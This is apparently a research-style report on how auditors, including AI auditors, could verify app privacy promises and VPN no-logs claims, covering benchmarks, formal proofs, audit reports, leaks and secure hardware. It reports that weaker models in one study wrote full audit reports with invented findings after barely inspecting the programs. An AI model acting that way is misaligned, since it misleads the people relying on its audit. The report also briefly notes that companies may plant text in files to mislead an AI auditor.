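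Some of this context could be legitimate evidence, since code that failed an earlier check probably deserves a closer look. But a closer look should find more real flaws without raising many more false alarms, and here the two rose almost exactly together. Half of the C and C++ samples were flawed, so about 50% of random flags would be correct. Whatever the wording, 49% to 55% of the models' flags were correct. The task was hard because the safe samples were counterparts of the flawed ones, and the researchers limited explanations to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning.

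Shahriar and colleagues studied security flaws, but the same choice of wording arises in instructions for a privacy audit. "Confirm that Drizzle honours its policy" and "find where Drizzle breaks its policy" describe the same audit, but the first may well produce fewer reported violations. An audit report should therefore include the exact prompt. A tester could also run both versions and treat a claim as undecided if the results differ.

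### Programs without source code

An outside auditor usually gets an app only in compiled form, as machine instructions. Compiling removes the developers' comments and often the names they gave to parts of the program. Working out what a compiled program does is called reverse engineering, and it has traditionally taken a skilled person hours or days.

Models do well on very small programs. For *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) built 12 puzzles from programs of 17 to 54 lines, each of which accepts only a certain password, key or file. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 11 of them, with a limit of five minutes and three attempts per puzzle.

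In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with 48 people who had analysed the same two programs in an earlier study. They scored each analysis on seven points, such as whether it identified how the program encrypted its data. The ten best people averaged 6.7 points on the first program and 5.5 on the second. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 and 6.0, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 had similar scores. These three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the ten best people took 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second.

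The comparison is limited to two small programs, which neither the people nor the models could run. The programs' source code was public before some of the models were trained, so those models may have seen it.

Weaker models scored zero in 17 runs. In about 70% of those runs, the model tried to inspect the program at most twice but still wrote a full report with invented findings. Anyone relying on an AI auditor should therefore ask for the log of what it opened as well as its conclusions.

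Larger programs are harder to analyze. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) describes SRE-Bench, a test built from 19 programs, averaging about 17,000 lines, that experts wrote from scratch and kept private. The researchers compiled the programs with different settings and added protections against analysis, producing 262 versions with six tasks each. In one group of tasks, the model has to work out a program's private network protocol well enough to communicate with its server. An auditor would need the same skill to interpret an app's traffic if the app used its own format.

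| Model | Versions with a gradable result, out of 262 | Versions with all six tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 |

GPT-5.5, which had solved nearly all of the tiny puzzles, fully solved only 4% of these versions. GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the versions that produced a gradable result but only 57% of the full set, because it often refused on security grounds. An auditor would face the same refusals, since reverse engineering an app to check its privacy policy looks much like reverse engineering it for an attack.

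Protection against analysis affected some models far more than others. On otherwise identical versions, it cut Claude Fable 5.1's average from 5.33 out of six tasks to 0.32, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were also tested without safety refusals or spending limits. Under these conditions, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of versions on an average attempt, and 99.2% in at least one of four attempts. The 99.2% figure depends on a grader that recognises the right answer. Without the grader, someone would have had to work out which attempts to believe on the 69 versions where some succeeded and others failed.

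An auditor can sometimes do that by experiment, for instance by using the recovered protocol to contact the server. There is no such experiment to confirm that a program never sends location data, and if all four attempts find no leak, they may all have missed the same code.

### Proof instead of judgement

*When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) distinguishes between claims that a single example can prove, such as that code contains a bug, and claims about every possible run, such as that a loop always terminates. A model can apply the wrong kind of reasoning to a claim. Most privacy promises are claims about every possible run. A formal proof can cover all of those runs, and ordinary software can check each step of the proof.

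In *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026), GPT-5.5 received the complete source code of a database's rules and had to judge which of 100 database states were legal. It rejected all 100, although 50 were legal. Ordinary programs built from the same rule files classified every state correctly.

To prove a privacy promise, someone first has to state it mathematically. One standard form is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. It means that changing the secret input never changes the observable output. If a program has a secret input *s* and other inputs *x*, and an observer sees the output *O*(*x*, *s*), noninterference requires that

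*O*(*x*, *s*₁) = *O*(*x*, *s*₂) for every *x* and every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂.

In Drizzle's case, the secret is the phone's location and the observer is the advertising network. Drizzle fails if the network could ever receive different messages from two copies of the app running under identical conditions, except that one phone is in Paris and the other in Rome.

This definition covers leaks that a search of the traffic would miss. Suppose Drizzle never sends coordinates to the network but requests French advertisements whenever the phone is in France. Lalaine, which looked for the phone's exact data in the traffic, would find no match, but the network would still learn which country the user was in.

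A verifier doesn't have to try every location. One method labels each variable in the program as secret or public and allows only public variables in messages to the advertising network. It then checks two rules:

1. The program never copies anything it computed from a secret into a public variable.
2. The program never changes a public variable or sends a message inside a branch that depends on a secret.

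If every line obeys both rules, the public variables take the same values in Paris and Rome, so the messages have the same content. The French advertisements break the second rule, because the program uses the location to choose the request. These basic rules don't cover differences in timing, which need further checks.

The rules also reject some harmless programs. If Drizzle checked the phone's country and then sent the same request either way, the request would reveal nothing about the country, but the code would still break the second rule. The method allows such false rejections so that it never accepts a program that violates the property it checks.

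No method can avoid this kind of compromise completely. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't.

Suppose an auditor could always tell whether an app ever sends the user's location. For any program *P*, we could build an app that runs *P* in isolation and sends the location only if *P* finishes. The auditor's answer would then reveal whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so no such auditor can exist. A language model is also an algorithm, so the theorem applies to AI auditors however capable they become.

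The theorem rules out a method that gives the correct answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. It also allows a verifier that may answer "unknown", and developers can make that answer less common by writing code that is easy to verify. Drizzle's developers could, for example, keep everything that handles location in one small module.

Language models can help by writing the proofs. If a model makes a mistake, the checking software rejects the proof, so the model doesn't have to be trustworthy.

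The checking software cannot verify that the formal statement means what the policy says. Suppose Drizzle's policy promises never to share location with third parties, and an engineer translates this as "the value from the phone's location function never affects a message to any of these 40 advertising addresses". Even if the proof of that statement is flawless, Drizzle could still break its promise. It could infer the user's town from the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks and share it with an advertiser, send coordinates to a 41st address, or send them to its own server, which passes them on.

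A translation can also be too strict. If the policy lets Drizzle tell advertisers a user's country, it permits the French advertisements, but plain noninterference forbids them. The engineer then has to add an exception for the country and nothing more precise.

A page of formal statements is much easier to review than 17,000 lines of code, so a proof greatly reduces the judgement an audit needs. The remaining judgement is about what the policy promises, and even trained readers can disagree on that.

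## Verifying that a service keeps no logs

Because a no-logs claim is about what a company's servers store, some VPN companies have hired outside firms to inspect their servers. People carried out these audits, but an AI auditor would also need the company to give it access to those machines.

### What a VPN could record

A VPN company could keep an activity log of the sites a customer looks up, the addresses the customer connects to, and any content that the site itself doesn't encrypt. It could also keep a connection log of details about VPN use, such as the customer's own IP address, the server used, the times of connecting and disconnecting, and the amount of data transferred.

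A connection log can identify someone even if it contains no browsing history. When police trace an attack to a VPN server, they have the server's IP address and a time, and want to know who was using the server then. *47 requests, zero answers* (White, 2026) describes 47 legal orders, each asking Proton VPN to identify the user behind a server address and a timestamp. Proton replied that it had no such data.

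Services that promise "no logs" usually still keep some records. The table shows what ExpressVPN, one of the largest VPN companies, promised in February 2025, according to the policy excerpts in KPMG's *ExpressVPN ISAE (UK) 3000 Type I Independent Reasonable Assurance Report* (2025).

| Kind of record | ExpressVPN's policy |
|---|---|
| Browsing history, destinations, content and site look-ups | Never kept |
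| Customer's IP address, outgoing IP address, time of connection, length of session | Never kept |
| Date of connection, VPN location, customer's country and internet provider, amount of data | Kept |
| Apps and app versions the customer has activated | Kept |

ExpressVPN's servers write one record per connection, containing the items in the third row, the type of VPN connection, and a scrambled version of a random username. The company can still identify the customer despite the scrambling. In the policy's example, ExpressVPN may know that "our customer John" connected to its New York location on Tuesday and transferred 823 MB that day. It promises not to know which sites John visited or at what time of day he connected.

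Other companies make different exceptions. In 2019, IVPN, a smaller service, kept temporary records of current sessions to limit how widely customers could share an account. A company can also monitor traffic without logging it. According to *Verification of Proton VPN's No-Log policy* (Matyja and Szymczak, 2025), Proton's free servers inspect traffic to block BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, but store nothing about it. An auditor has to test the company's own list of exceptions, because the phrase "no logs" doesn't make clear whether any of these practices is allowed.

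### Reasonable assurance, at one date

The accounting firm KPMG reviewed ExpressVPN under the British version of ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance engagements on subjects other than past financial results. In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gives a formal conclusion on a company's statement. The standard's current text, *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, 2013), defines two levels of assurance.

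For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces "engagement risk" to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion, such as that a description is fair. Engagement risk, the accountants' term for the risk of a false acceptance, is the risk of reaching an inappropriate conclusion when the company's statement is materially wrong. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk. The practitioner then states the conclusion in negative form, that nothing came to their attention to suggest the statement was materially wrong.

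Neither definition gives a number, so "reasonable assurance" can't be compared with a 95% confidence level or a language model's measured error rate. Nobody has given accounting firms a set of VPN services, some of which secretly keep logs, and counted how many of those the firms passed.

Reports also differ in the time they cover. The terms "Type I" and "Type II" come from ISAE 3402, a related standard on outsourced services that affect their clients' financial reporting, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants adopted as *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022). A Type I report covers whether a company's controls existed and were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period. For example, if a company requires two people to approve any change to its server code, the auditor for a Type I report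 checks that the rule is in place. For a Type II report, the auditor also takes changes from across the period and checks that two people approved them.

KPMG's opinion in its Type I report on ExpressVPN was that, as at 28 February 2025, the company's description of its VPN servers was fair and the controls were suitably designed to achieve their objectives "if the described Control Activities operated effectively". KPMG did not test whether the controls operated effectively over time and gave no opinion on that.

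The report lists 29 controls under six objectives, such as not logging users' activity and protecting the servers from tampering. KPMG typically tested each control on a single item. It inspected the settings of one service that handles customers' connections and found that the service discarded its output. It checked that a file written to a server disappeared when the server restarted. It also found that ExpressVPN's system had blocked a code change that lacked a valid signature. KPMG noted no exceptions for any of the controls.

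KPMG's opinion covers only the quoted excerpts of the privacy policy and does not address compliance with the law. KPMG accepts no responsibility to ExpressVPN's customers and warns that controls of this kind can't guarantee protection against collusion by people in positions of authority. This is a large exception for a no-logs claim, because the people who run the company are the most able to turn logging on.

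Public accounts of the report left out some of these limits. ExpressVPN announced that KPMG had given reasonable assurance that its systems "functioned as designed", but KPMG's opinion was about the design. Engadget's *ExpressVPN's external auditors confirm no-logs policy as of February* correctly explained the difference between the two types of report. But it also quoted a sentence as KPMG's finding that says controls provide reasonable assurance that the servers do not collect activity logs. In KPMG's report, that sentence is the objective KPMG assessed the controls against.

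In *Security audits & ISO certifications*, a post on ExpressVPN's blog, Raath (2026) writes that the company is aligning its no-logs review with SOC 2, an American framework for reporting on security controls, to show that its controls work "day in and day out".

A long review does not necessarily produce a Type II report. Deloitte spent more than a month on its late-2025 review of NordVPN, but NordVPN describes the result as a point-in-time assessment of how its systems were designed and implemented.

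### Logging in to the servers

Security firms usually examine the machines more directly. *DuckDuckGo VPN No-Log Policy Audit* (Szymczak and Rzepecki, 2026) describes a review by the Polish firm Securitum of the VPN sold by the search company DuckDuckGo. *IVPN Privacy & No-Log Audit Report 03.2019* (Heiderich, Krein and Larsson, 2019) describes an earlier review of IVPN by the Berlin firm Cure53. The table compares these two reviews with KPMG's. "Root access" means unrestricted control of a server.

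| | KPMG on ExpressVPN | Szymczak and Rzepecki on DuckDuckGo | Heiderich and colleagues on IVPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the evidence | 28 February 2025 | October 2025 to January 2026 | March 2019 |
| Effort | Not stated | 12 person-days | Three people, seven days |
| Access | Interviews, documents, settings and system records | Source code, and root access that DuckDuckGo's staff managed | Direct root access |
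| Items examined | Mostly one selected example per control | Randomly chosen servers, number not stated | Servers the auditors picked from IVPN's list |
| Left out | Operation over time, most of the privacy policy | No list of exclusions | Apps, billing, customer records, defences against hackers |
| Conclusion | Controls suitably designed | The service "fully complies", as configured at the time | Claims truthful within the defined scope |

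Securitum's auditors tested nine claims about DuckDuckGo's VPN and marked all of them "Confirmed". They read the source code of Wedge, the program that manages VPN connections on the servers, and the scripts that set up each new server. They searched live servers for monitoring programs and log files. One of the confirmed claims was that DuckDuckGo requires a second person to approve changes to logging settings, but the auditors found that a broad group of people could potentially write to the code repositories, and recommended stricter checks.

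The conclusion that the service fully complies goes further than the evidence, which is that the auditors found no logging in the code and servers they examined. Securitum was more careful in its 2025 report on Proton. Matyja and Szymczak explain that they watched Proton's engineers demonstrate the systems, and that this differs from an unsupervised forensic investigation. They examined a sample of servers and excluded the VPN's source code and the system that builds and installs new software. Securitum's fifth annual review of Proton, in May 2026, had similar limits, according to CyberInsider.

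At IVPN, Cure53's auditors could also connect as ordinary customers, which helped them find the one flaw they reported. Before a device can visit a site, it asks a Domain Name System (DNS) server for the site's numerical address. The auditors contacted their own test domain through the VPN, then logged in to the VPN server and found the domain in its DNS cache, a list of recent answers kept to save time. The cache did not record who made each request, but if only one customer was connected when an entry appeared, anyone who could see both the cache and the connection could work out who had made it. IVPN reduced the cache size to zero during the audit.

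DuckDuckGo's servers also cache DNS answers, for up to 24 hours. Szymczak and Rzepecki accepted this because they judged the risk of linking a site to a user to be negligible. The cache exists only in memory, many customers share each server, and the requests carry no user identifiers. Their judgment is reasonable for a busy server but less so for a quiet one. Under the strictest reading of "no logs", which resembles noninterference, nothing left on the server should depend on which sites a customer visited, so a cache fails that test until it expires. Two competent firms therefore treated similar caches differently, with one having its client remove the cache and the other confirming the no-logs claim. An AI auditor would need to know which standard to apply before it started.

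### How much a sample of servers can show

Sampling servers works like sampling an app's sessions. If auditors choose 30 servers at random from a large network in which a share *p* keep logs, the chance that all 30 are clean is (1 − *p*)^30. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

An auditor who finds no logs on a random sample of 30 servers can be 95% confident only that at most about 9.5% of the company's servers keep logs. A company that logs on 1% of its servers would pass this audit 74% of the time, because 0.99^30 is about 0.74.

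| Randomly chosen servers, all clean | Share that could still be logging, at 95% confidence | Chance of missing a company that logs on 1% of servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |

Even the last row is little comfort to someone a government is looking for. If a company with 1,000 servers logs on just one of them, a random sample of 30 will miss it 97% of the time. A company that wanted to identify a particular customer might need to log only on the server that customer uses.

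The arithmetic also holds only if the auditors draw from a complete list and would recognise logging if they saw it. Cure53's auditors chose from a list supplied by IVPN, which matched the one on IVPN's public website. This is a useful check on the servers that customers connect to, but it would not reveal an unlisted machine that receives copies of those servers' records.

Auditors can justify a much stronger conclusion if all the servers run identical software. ExpressVPN packages its operating system and programs into a single file called an image. Two separate systems build the image from the same source code, and ExpressVPN signs it only if the two results match exactly. Each server loads the image into memory when it starts, and can't start unless the image has a valid signature. If all this works as described, an auditor can learn what software every server runs by reading one image.

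This inference holds only under several conditions:

- No server can start from a different image.
- The settings that a server downloads later can't turn logging on. ExpressVPN's servers fetch new configuration data every 15 minutes.
- Nobody can log in to a running server and change it. ExpressVPN disables ordinary remote access before a server begins to carry customers' traffic.
- The auditor examines every new image. ExpressVPN upgrades its servers weekly, so there was time for nine or ten upgrades between the date KPMG's report covers and the day KPMG signed it.

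KPMG tested some of these safeguards on selected examples. But the signature on an image shows only that ExpressVPN approved it. The company holds the signing key, so it could sign an image that keeps logs, and its servers would accept it. Customers would need a way to check for themselves which image a server is running, and remote attestation is an attempt to provide one.

DuckDuckGo uses the same scripts to set up every server, but this supports a weaker inference because a server can change afterwards. Securitum's auditors compared servers in different regions and found no differences in their logging settings. They still recommended closer monitoring for unauthorised changes, and DuckDuckGo then introduced that monitoring.

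Identical software also doesn't prevent recording outside the server. DuckDuckGo rents its VPN servers from two hosting companies. A company that monitored its own network could see which addresses connect to a server and which addresses the server contacts, even if the server's software were flawless.

### Seizures, court cases and leaks

Police and hackers don't give a company time to prepare, so what they find can be better evidence than an audit. In February 2026, Dutch authorities seized a server belonging to the VPN company Windscribe. TechRadar's *Dutch authorities seized one of Windscribe VPN's servers* quotes the company as saying the authorities would find only a standard Ubuntu installation, because its servers keep everything in memory and lose it when the power goes off. According to Tom's Hardware, users of X pointed out that investigators can keep a seized server running and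 copy its memory.

The seizure would be a good test if the Dutch authorities published what they found. So far the public has only Windscribe's prediction of what they would find. A memory-only design also doesn't prove that a company keeps no logs, since a server can send a record to another machine a second after creating it. The design mainly protects customers against someone who takes the server.

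Court cases put more pressure on a company to produce any logs it has. Greek authorities traced a break-in to a Windscribe server in Finland and charged the company's founder, Yegor Sak. A court in Athens acquitted him after two years of legal proceedings, according to the company announcement in Schneier on Security's *Windscribe Acquitted on Charges of Not Collecting Users' Data*. Someone facing a criminal conviction has a strong reason to hand over any log that would identify the real culprit, so his failure to produce one is better evidence that none existed than a routine refusal would be. Proton VPN reports that it could not comply with a 2019 order to identify a user because it had no logs. Each case covers only particular users at a particular time, and companies are more likely to publicise the cases that went well.

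Some court records have contradicted companies' no-logs claims. PureVPN said it kept no logs, but in October 2017 an FBI agent's affidavit in a Massachusetts cyberstalking case described records from the company. PureVPN had determined that the same customer used its service from two internet addresses, one at the suspect's home and the other at his workplace. A company could keep that information without recording which sites its customers visited, so a customer who understood "no logs" to mean only "no browsing history" might not have expected it.

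Leaks have exposed other companies. WeLiveSecurity (2020) reported that seven VPN services that claimed to keep no logs of users' online activities had left 1.2 terabytes of private user data on an unprotected shared server. The data may have covered as many as 20 million people. In December 2025, one of the seven, UFO VPN, asked the site to add that it had "fully disabled VPN logging", which suggests that it had previously kept some logs. WeLiveSecurity had not verified the statement.

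A more recent case, still in dispute, is the July 2026 leak of a database attributed to the Russian service SplitVPN. *SplitVPN breach reveals 58 million hidden connection logs* (Constantinescu, 2026) describes the database as reportedly containing 23.4 million user records and nearly 58 million entries that show when specific devices connected to VPN servers, but not which sites they visited. Have I Been Pwned's *SplitVPN Data Breach*, an entry in a public register of leaks, confirms that the breach exposed customers' email and IP addresses but does not mention connection logs. SplitVPN told TechRadar that allegations that it keeps logs are false (*This Russian VPN has been accused of breaching its no-log policy*). If the entries are genuine, they are connection logs of the kind ExpressVPN promises never to keep.

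A service's users can be identified even if it keeps no logs. In May 2026, French and Dutch authorities shut down First VPN, a service for criminals that had promised to store no data, and told its users that they had been identified. Eurojust (2026), the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, explains that investigators had gained access to the service and obtained traffic data before it went offline. The investigators could have recorded that traffic themselves, so the identifications don't prove that First VPN broke its promise.

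### When a court overrides the promise

A legal order can force a company to keep data that it promised in good faith to delete. OpenAI normally deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days after a user deleted them. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve output data that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search the conversations for copies of their articles.

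OpenAI objected to the preservation order but had to comply. The order affected most ChatGPT users, including people unconnected to the case. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the data it had already saved under the order.

An auditor who examined OpenAI's systems in April 2025 could have found a working deletion routine and correctly reported that deleted chats disappeared within 30 days. By June that report would have been wrong about most users, because OpenAI was legally required to keep their deleted chats. The written policy remained true, since OpenAI's terms allowed it to keep data longer when the law required it. But users who remembered only the 30 days were mistaken about what would happen to their chats.

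The order did not affect business customers with zero-data-retention contracts, because OpenAI did not store their conversations. A promise not to create a record therefore withstands a preservation order better than a promise to delete one. But some countries can require a company to start recording. In 2021, Proton's email service logged the IP address of a French climate activist after receiving a binding order from the Swiss authorities. In 2024, Proton VPN said that Swiss law at the time did not require its VPN to keep logs.

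An auditor cannot predict such an order by inspecting code or servers, but can at least read the legal exceptions in the policy, find out which country's courts have jurisdiction over the company, and state the date the evidence applies to. The company may also be forbidden to disclose an order, in which case only the servers would show the change.

### What an AI auditor could add

The KPMG, Securitum and Cure53 reports describe interviews, inspections and ordinary software tools, but no use of AI. The closest thing they describe is Infra Audit, a program Proton uses to check its own servers. It periodically collects the state of the servers and flags differences from an approved version. Matyja and Szymczak describe it as automated analysis.

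An AI auditor's clearest advantage would be how much it could check. KPMG's staff checked whether two people had approved one selected code change. A program could check the approvals on every change made that year, and a language model could read the changes. The AI auditor could also compare the active settings of every server instead of 30, which would make sampling unnecessary. It could repeat the work every week, giving customers something closer to a Type II report than most of them get now.

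Ordinary code can do much of this. ExpressVPN's system already rejects a change to certain network settings if the word "log" appears in them. But a program can record people's activity without using that word. For example, if a developer added each customer's city to the record that ExpressVPN's servers write for every connection, and called the new field "region", the search would miss it. A model that read the change alongside the privacy policy could notice that the policy mentions the customer's country and internet provider, but not their city.

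The model would also raise false alarms. If one of 1,000 changes to a VPN's code introduced logging, a model with the error rates Farrag measured for newer models would almost certainly flag that change, along with about 37 harmless ones. The error rates would probably be higher on real server code, but an engineer can still review 38 changes much more carefully than 1,000.

Other steps depend on access, and a better model wouldn't help with them. Heiderich and colleagues warn that a company could give its auditors specially prepared systems, which would be "nearly impossible" to detect. An AI auditor that received every configuration file every hour would have the same problem if the company's own software supplied the files. It could confirm that logging was turned off in every file it received, but not that the files came from the servers customers were using or that no other servers existed.

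Giving the AI auditor permanent root access would reduce this dependence but put customers' privacy at risk. Cure53's auditors had full control of IVPN's servers for about a week. An AI auditor with the same control all year could see the traffic that the company promises not to record, as could anyone who broke into the auditor. Someone would therefore have to verify that the auditor itself kept no logs. It would be safer to let the auditor read the software and settings but not customers' traffic.

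## AI audits of private code inside secure hardware

Most companies treat their server code as a trade secret and won't give it to an outside auditor. A company that does could still run a different program from the one it gave the auditor. Several researchers hope to solve both problems with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. An AI auditor inside a TEE could read the code without passing it on, and customers can use the same kind of hardware to check which program a server has loaded.

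### How remote attestation works

The operator of an ordinary computer can read the memory of every program on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) blocks the operator's access to part of that memory. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

A distant customer can't see whether a server has a TEE or what is in it. Remote attestation, a hardware-signed report on the code loaded in a TEE, provides the evidence. Suppose Drizzle, the imaginary weather app, prepares its forecasts in a TEE on the company's server. Before the app sends anyone's location, it can check the server:

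1. When the server loads the forecast program into the TEE, the processor computes a hash of the program's code and starting data. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same one, so it works as a fingerprint.
2. The app sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
3. The processor puts the fingerprint and the random number into a report and signs it with a key tied to the chip.
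4. The app makes three checks, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the fingerprint must match the expected one, and the random number must be the one the app just sent. The last check stops the server from reusing an old report.

The program can also add its own data to the report, such as an encryption key it has just created. If the app encrypts the user's location with that key, only the program inside the TEE can read it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, explains that without attestation, an attacker could run the program unprotected, alter it before loading it, or replace it, and the customer couldn't tell.

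The fingerprint describes the program when it was loaded. If the program later downloads new settings, as ExpressVPN's servers do every 15 minutes, the fingerprint stays the same, so something else has to check the new settings. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated breaches of TEEs themselves, so every guarantee below assumes an uncompromised chip, an honest manufacturer and a host that keeps attackers away from the machine.

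### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

A matching fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. If Drizzle's server program sold users' locations, and Drizzle published that program's fingerprint, the app's three checks would all succeed.

With open-source software, someone can close this gap by reading the source code, compiling it and comparing the resulting program's fingerprint with the one from the server. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces the same program, byte for byte. Even a date inserted by the compiler can prevent a match.

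Reproducible builds are rare among TEE deployments. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 deployments from a public list of SGX projects and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. Only 27 offered both source code and a fingerprint or finished program to compare it with. The researchers reproduced seven of these from public instructions and three more with information from the developers, for a total of 37%. They could not link the other 105 deployments, 91% of the sample, to any source code, though many of those had never offered their source. Ten of the 12 developers they interviewed said they did not prioritise or consider reproducibility.

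The VPN company VP.NET uses attestation to support its claim that it keeps no logs. In *Verified privacy and VPNs*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Karpelès (2025) announced that VP.NET had released its server program's source code, so anyone could compile it and compare the fingerprint. The company says it "physically cannot monitor, log, or reveal your activity", according to Tom's Guide's *'Don't trust, verify'*.

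Paul, who replied on the mailing list, asked what this protects against, since the decrypted traffic still leaves the TEE. Karpelès answered that the program inside the TEE also handles logins and routing, so an administrator can see traffic going in and out but not which customer it belongs to. This is an improvement on an ordinary VPN server, but an operator who recorded both sides could still try to match packets by size and timing, especially when few customers were connected. Attestation can help show that the program keeps no log, but it can't rule out someone near the server recording the traffic.

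ExpressVPN uses a similar technology from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for dedicated IP addresses, each belonging to one customer. AWS's *expressvpn case study* describes the protected code as unable to create logs. A fingerprint can't confirm this vendor's claim unless someone has also read the code.

Some AI services offer attestation too. Allen and colleagues list several companies that run language models in TEEs, which lets customers check the software that handles their prompts. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes how developers can prove that an AI agent's response passed through a particular safety filter. The filter is open source, so users can find out what it does.

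*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes a relay for requests to AI models, with code short enough for one user, or that user's own AI coding agent, to audit and rebuild. According to the paper, such an audit hinders a malicious author but can't rule one out.

All of these methods except ExpressVPN's depend on public code. If the code is secret, customers can confirm only that the code running on the server matches the published fingerprint.

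### A language model as the trusted third party

The usual way to check private information is to hire a third party that both sides trust, such as an accounting firm bound by a confidentiality agreement. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic alternative that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. But someone has to express the statement mathematically, and the proof takes more computing resources as the amount of computation it covers grows. Both requirements make a claim such as "this program honours that privacy policy" hard to prove this way.

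Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google argued in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (January 2025) that a capable language model could replace the third party. The two sides agree on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model reads the private data, gives one of the permitted answers and keeps nothing afterwards. A TEE can enforce much of this, although the researchers noted that TEEs were then awkward to use for large models.

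One of their examples is a regulator that wants to check a company's data protection promises, such as not storing unencrypted passwords. The model would read the company's code and database and could answer only "YES" or "NO". The suggested prompt, however, asks for "YES" if the company stores private data in a way that would endanger customers after a breach. A company could encrypt every password, as promised, and still get a "YES" because it stored home addresses carelessly. The hardware would ensure that the model used this prompt, but the prompt doesn't test whether the company kept its promise.

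Shumailov and colleagues describe the result as a "soft guarantee", because it depends on the model's ability. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, on the simple task of checking whether someone had coloured the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points matched. The model recognised only 14% of the correct colourings, though 83% of the colourings it approved were correct. The researchers also found that models succeeded more often at writing an ordinary program to check the colouring than at checking it themselves, and this still applies.

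### Agentic Witnessing

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, April 2026) turned this idea into a detailed procedure and tested it on real code. The procedure involves three parties: the Verifier, who wants something checked; the Prover, who owns the private files; and the Auditor, an AI agent in a TEE. The Auditor's program is public, so the other two parties can use attestation to confirm that the Auditor is running that program.

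Suppose a regulator is the Verifier and Drizzle's owner is the Prover. The audit would go like this:

1. The company sets limits, for example 40 questions from the regulator and 50 file requests by the auditor for each question.
2. The company computes a hash of every file in its code and gives the auditor a signed list of them.
3. The regulator's own AI agent breaks a broad question, such as whether the code shares location, into narrow ones. It chooses each question after seeing the previous answer.
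4. To answer a question, the auditor lists, searches and reads files on the company's computer. It computes the hash of each file it receives and stops the audit if the hash differs from the one on the list.
5. A filter allows only four answers: true, false, unsure and error. The regulator receives the answer without any reasons. The auditor encrypts its reasoning so that only the company can open it.

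The list of hashes prevents the company from swapping a file during the audit. To stop either side from rewriting the record later, the company and the auditor also keep a running fingerprint of their exchange. It starts with *H*₀, a hash of the file list and the session's limits. After each request *q*ᵢ and reply *a*ᵢ, both sides compute

*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, *q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ).

Each value depends on everything before it, so removing or changing one message would change the final value, which both sides sign. If the audit led to a court case, the company could unlock the reasoning and show which files the auditor had read. The record would also preserve any text the company had planted in its files to mislead the model.

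Rowstron used two formal-verification tools to prove properties of this procedure, including that nobody can forge or alter the record. The proofs cover messages and signatures, but they don't show that the auditor is right when it answers "true".

### What 40 questions can reveal

A dishonest regulator could use the questions to copy secrets, starting with "Is the first bit of the encryption key a 1?" The limit on the number of questions is meant to prevent this. Each answer is one of four possibilities, so it reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, which is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key or any useful amount of code.

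The 80-bit limit applies to one session. Four sessions could reveal 320 bits, so the company also has to limit how many sessions it allows. Even a single answer can be valuable if it tells a competitor which supplier Drizzle uses or whether a planned feature exists. The calculation leaves out the time the auditor takes to answer, which may reveal something about the files. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same amount of time, but did not build this into the system.

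The limit may also be too tight for a thorough audit. In Rowstron's main test, each of the 21 audits covered five broad questions, and seven audits used more than 40 narrow questions each. The longest used 54, which would allow up to 108 bits if the company treated it as one session.

### The test on 21 code collections

Rowstron first tried the system on its own code and a draft of the paper about it. The draft described limits on questions, but Rowstron had not yet programmed them, and the system reported that they were missing. This is only one case, but it is close to a policy audit, which has to find safeguards that are described but missing from the software.

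For the main test, Rowstron took 21 published computer-science papers with public code and treated the code as private. The auditor used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Rowstron then repeated each audit, replacing the correct paper with one chosen at random from the other 20. Only the first two of the five questions mention the paper, so only those two answers should change.

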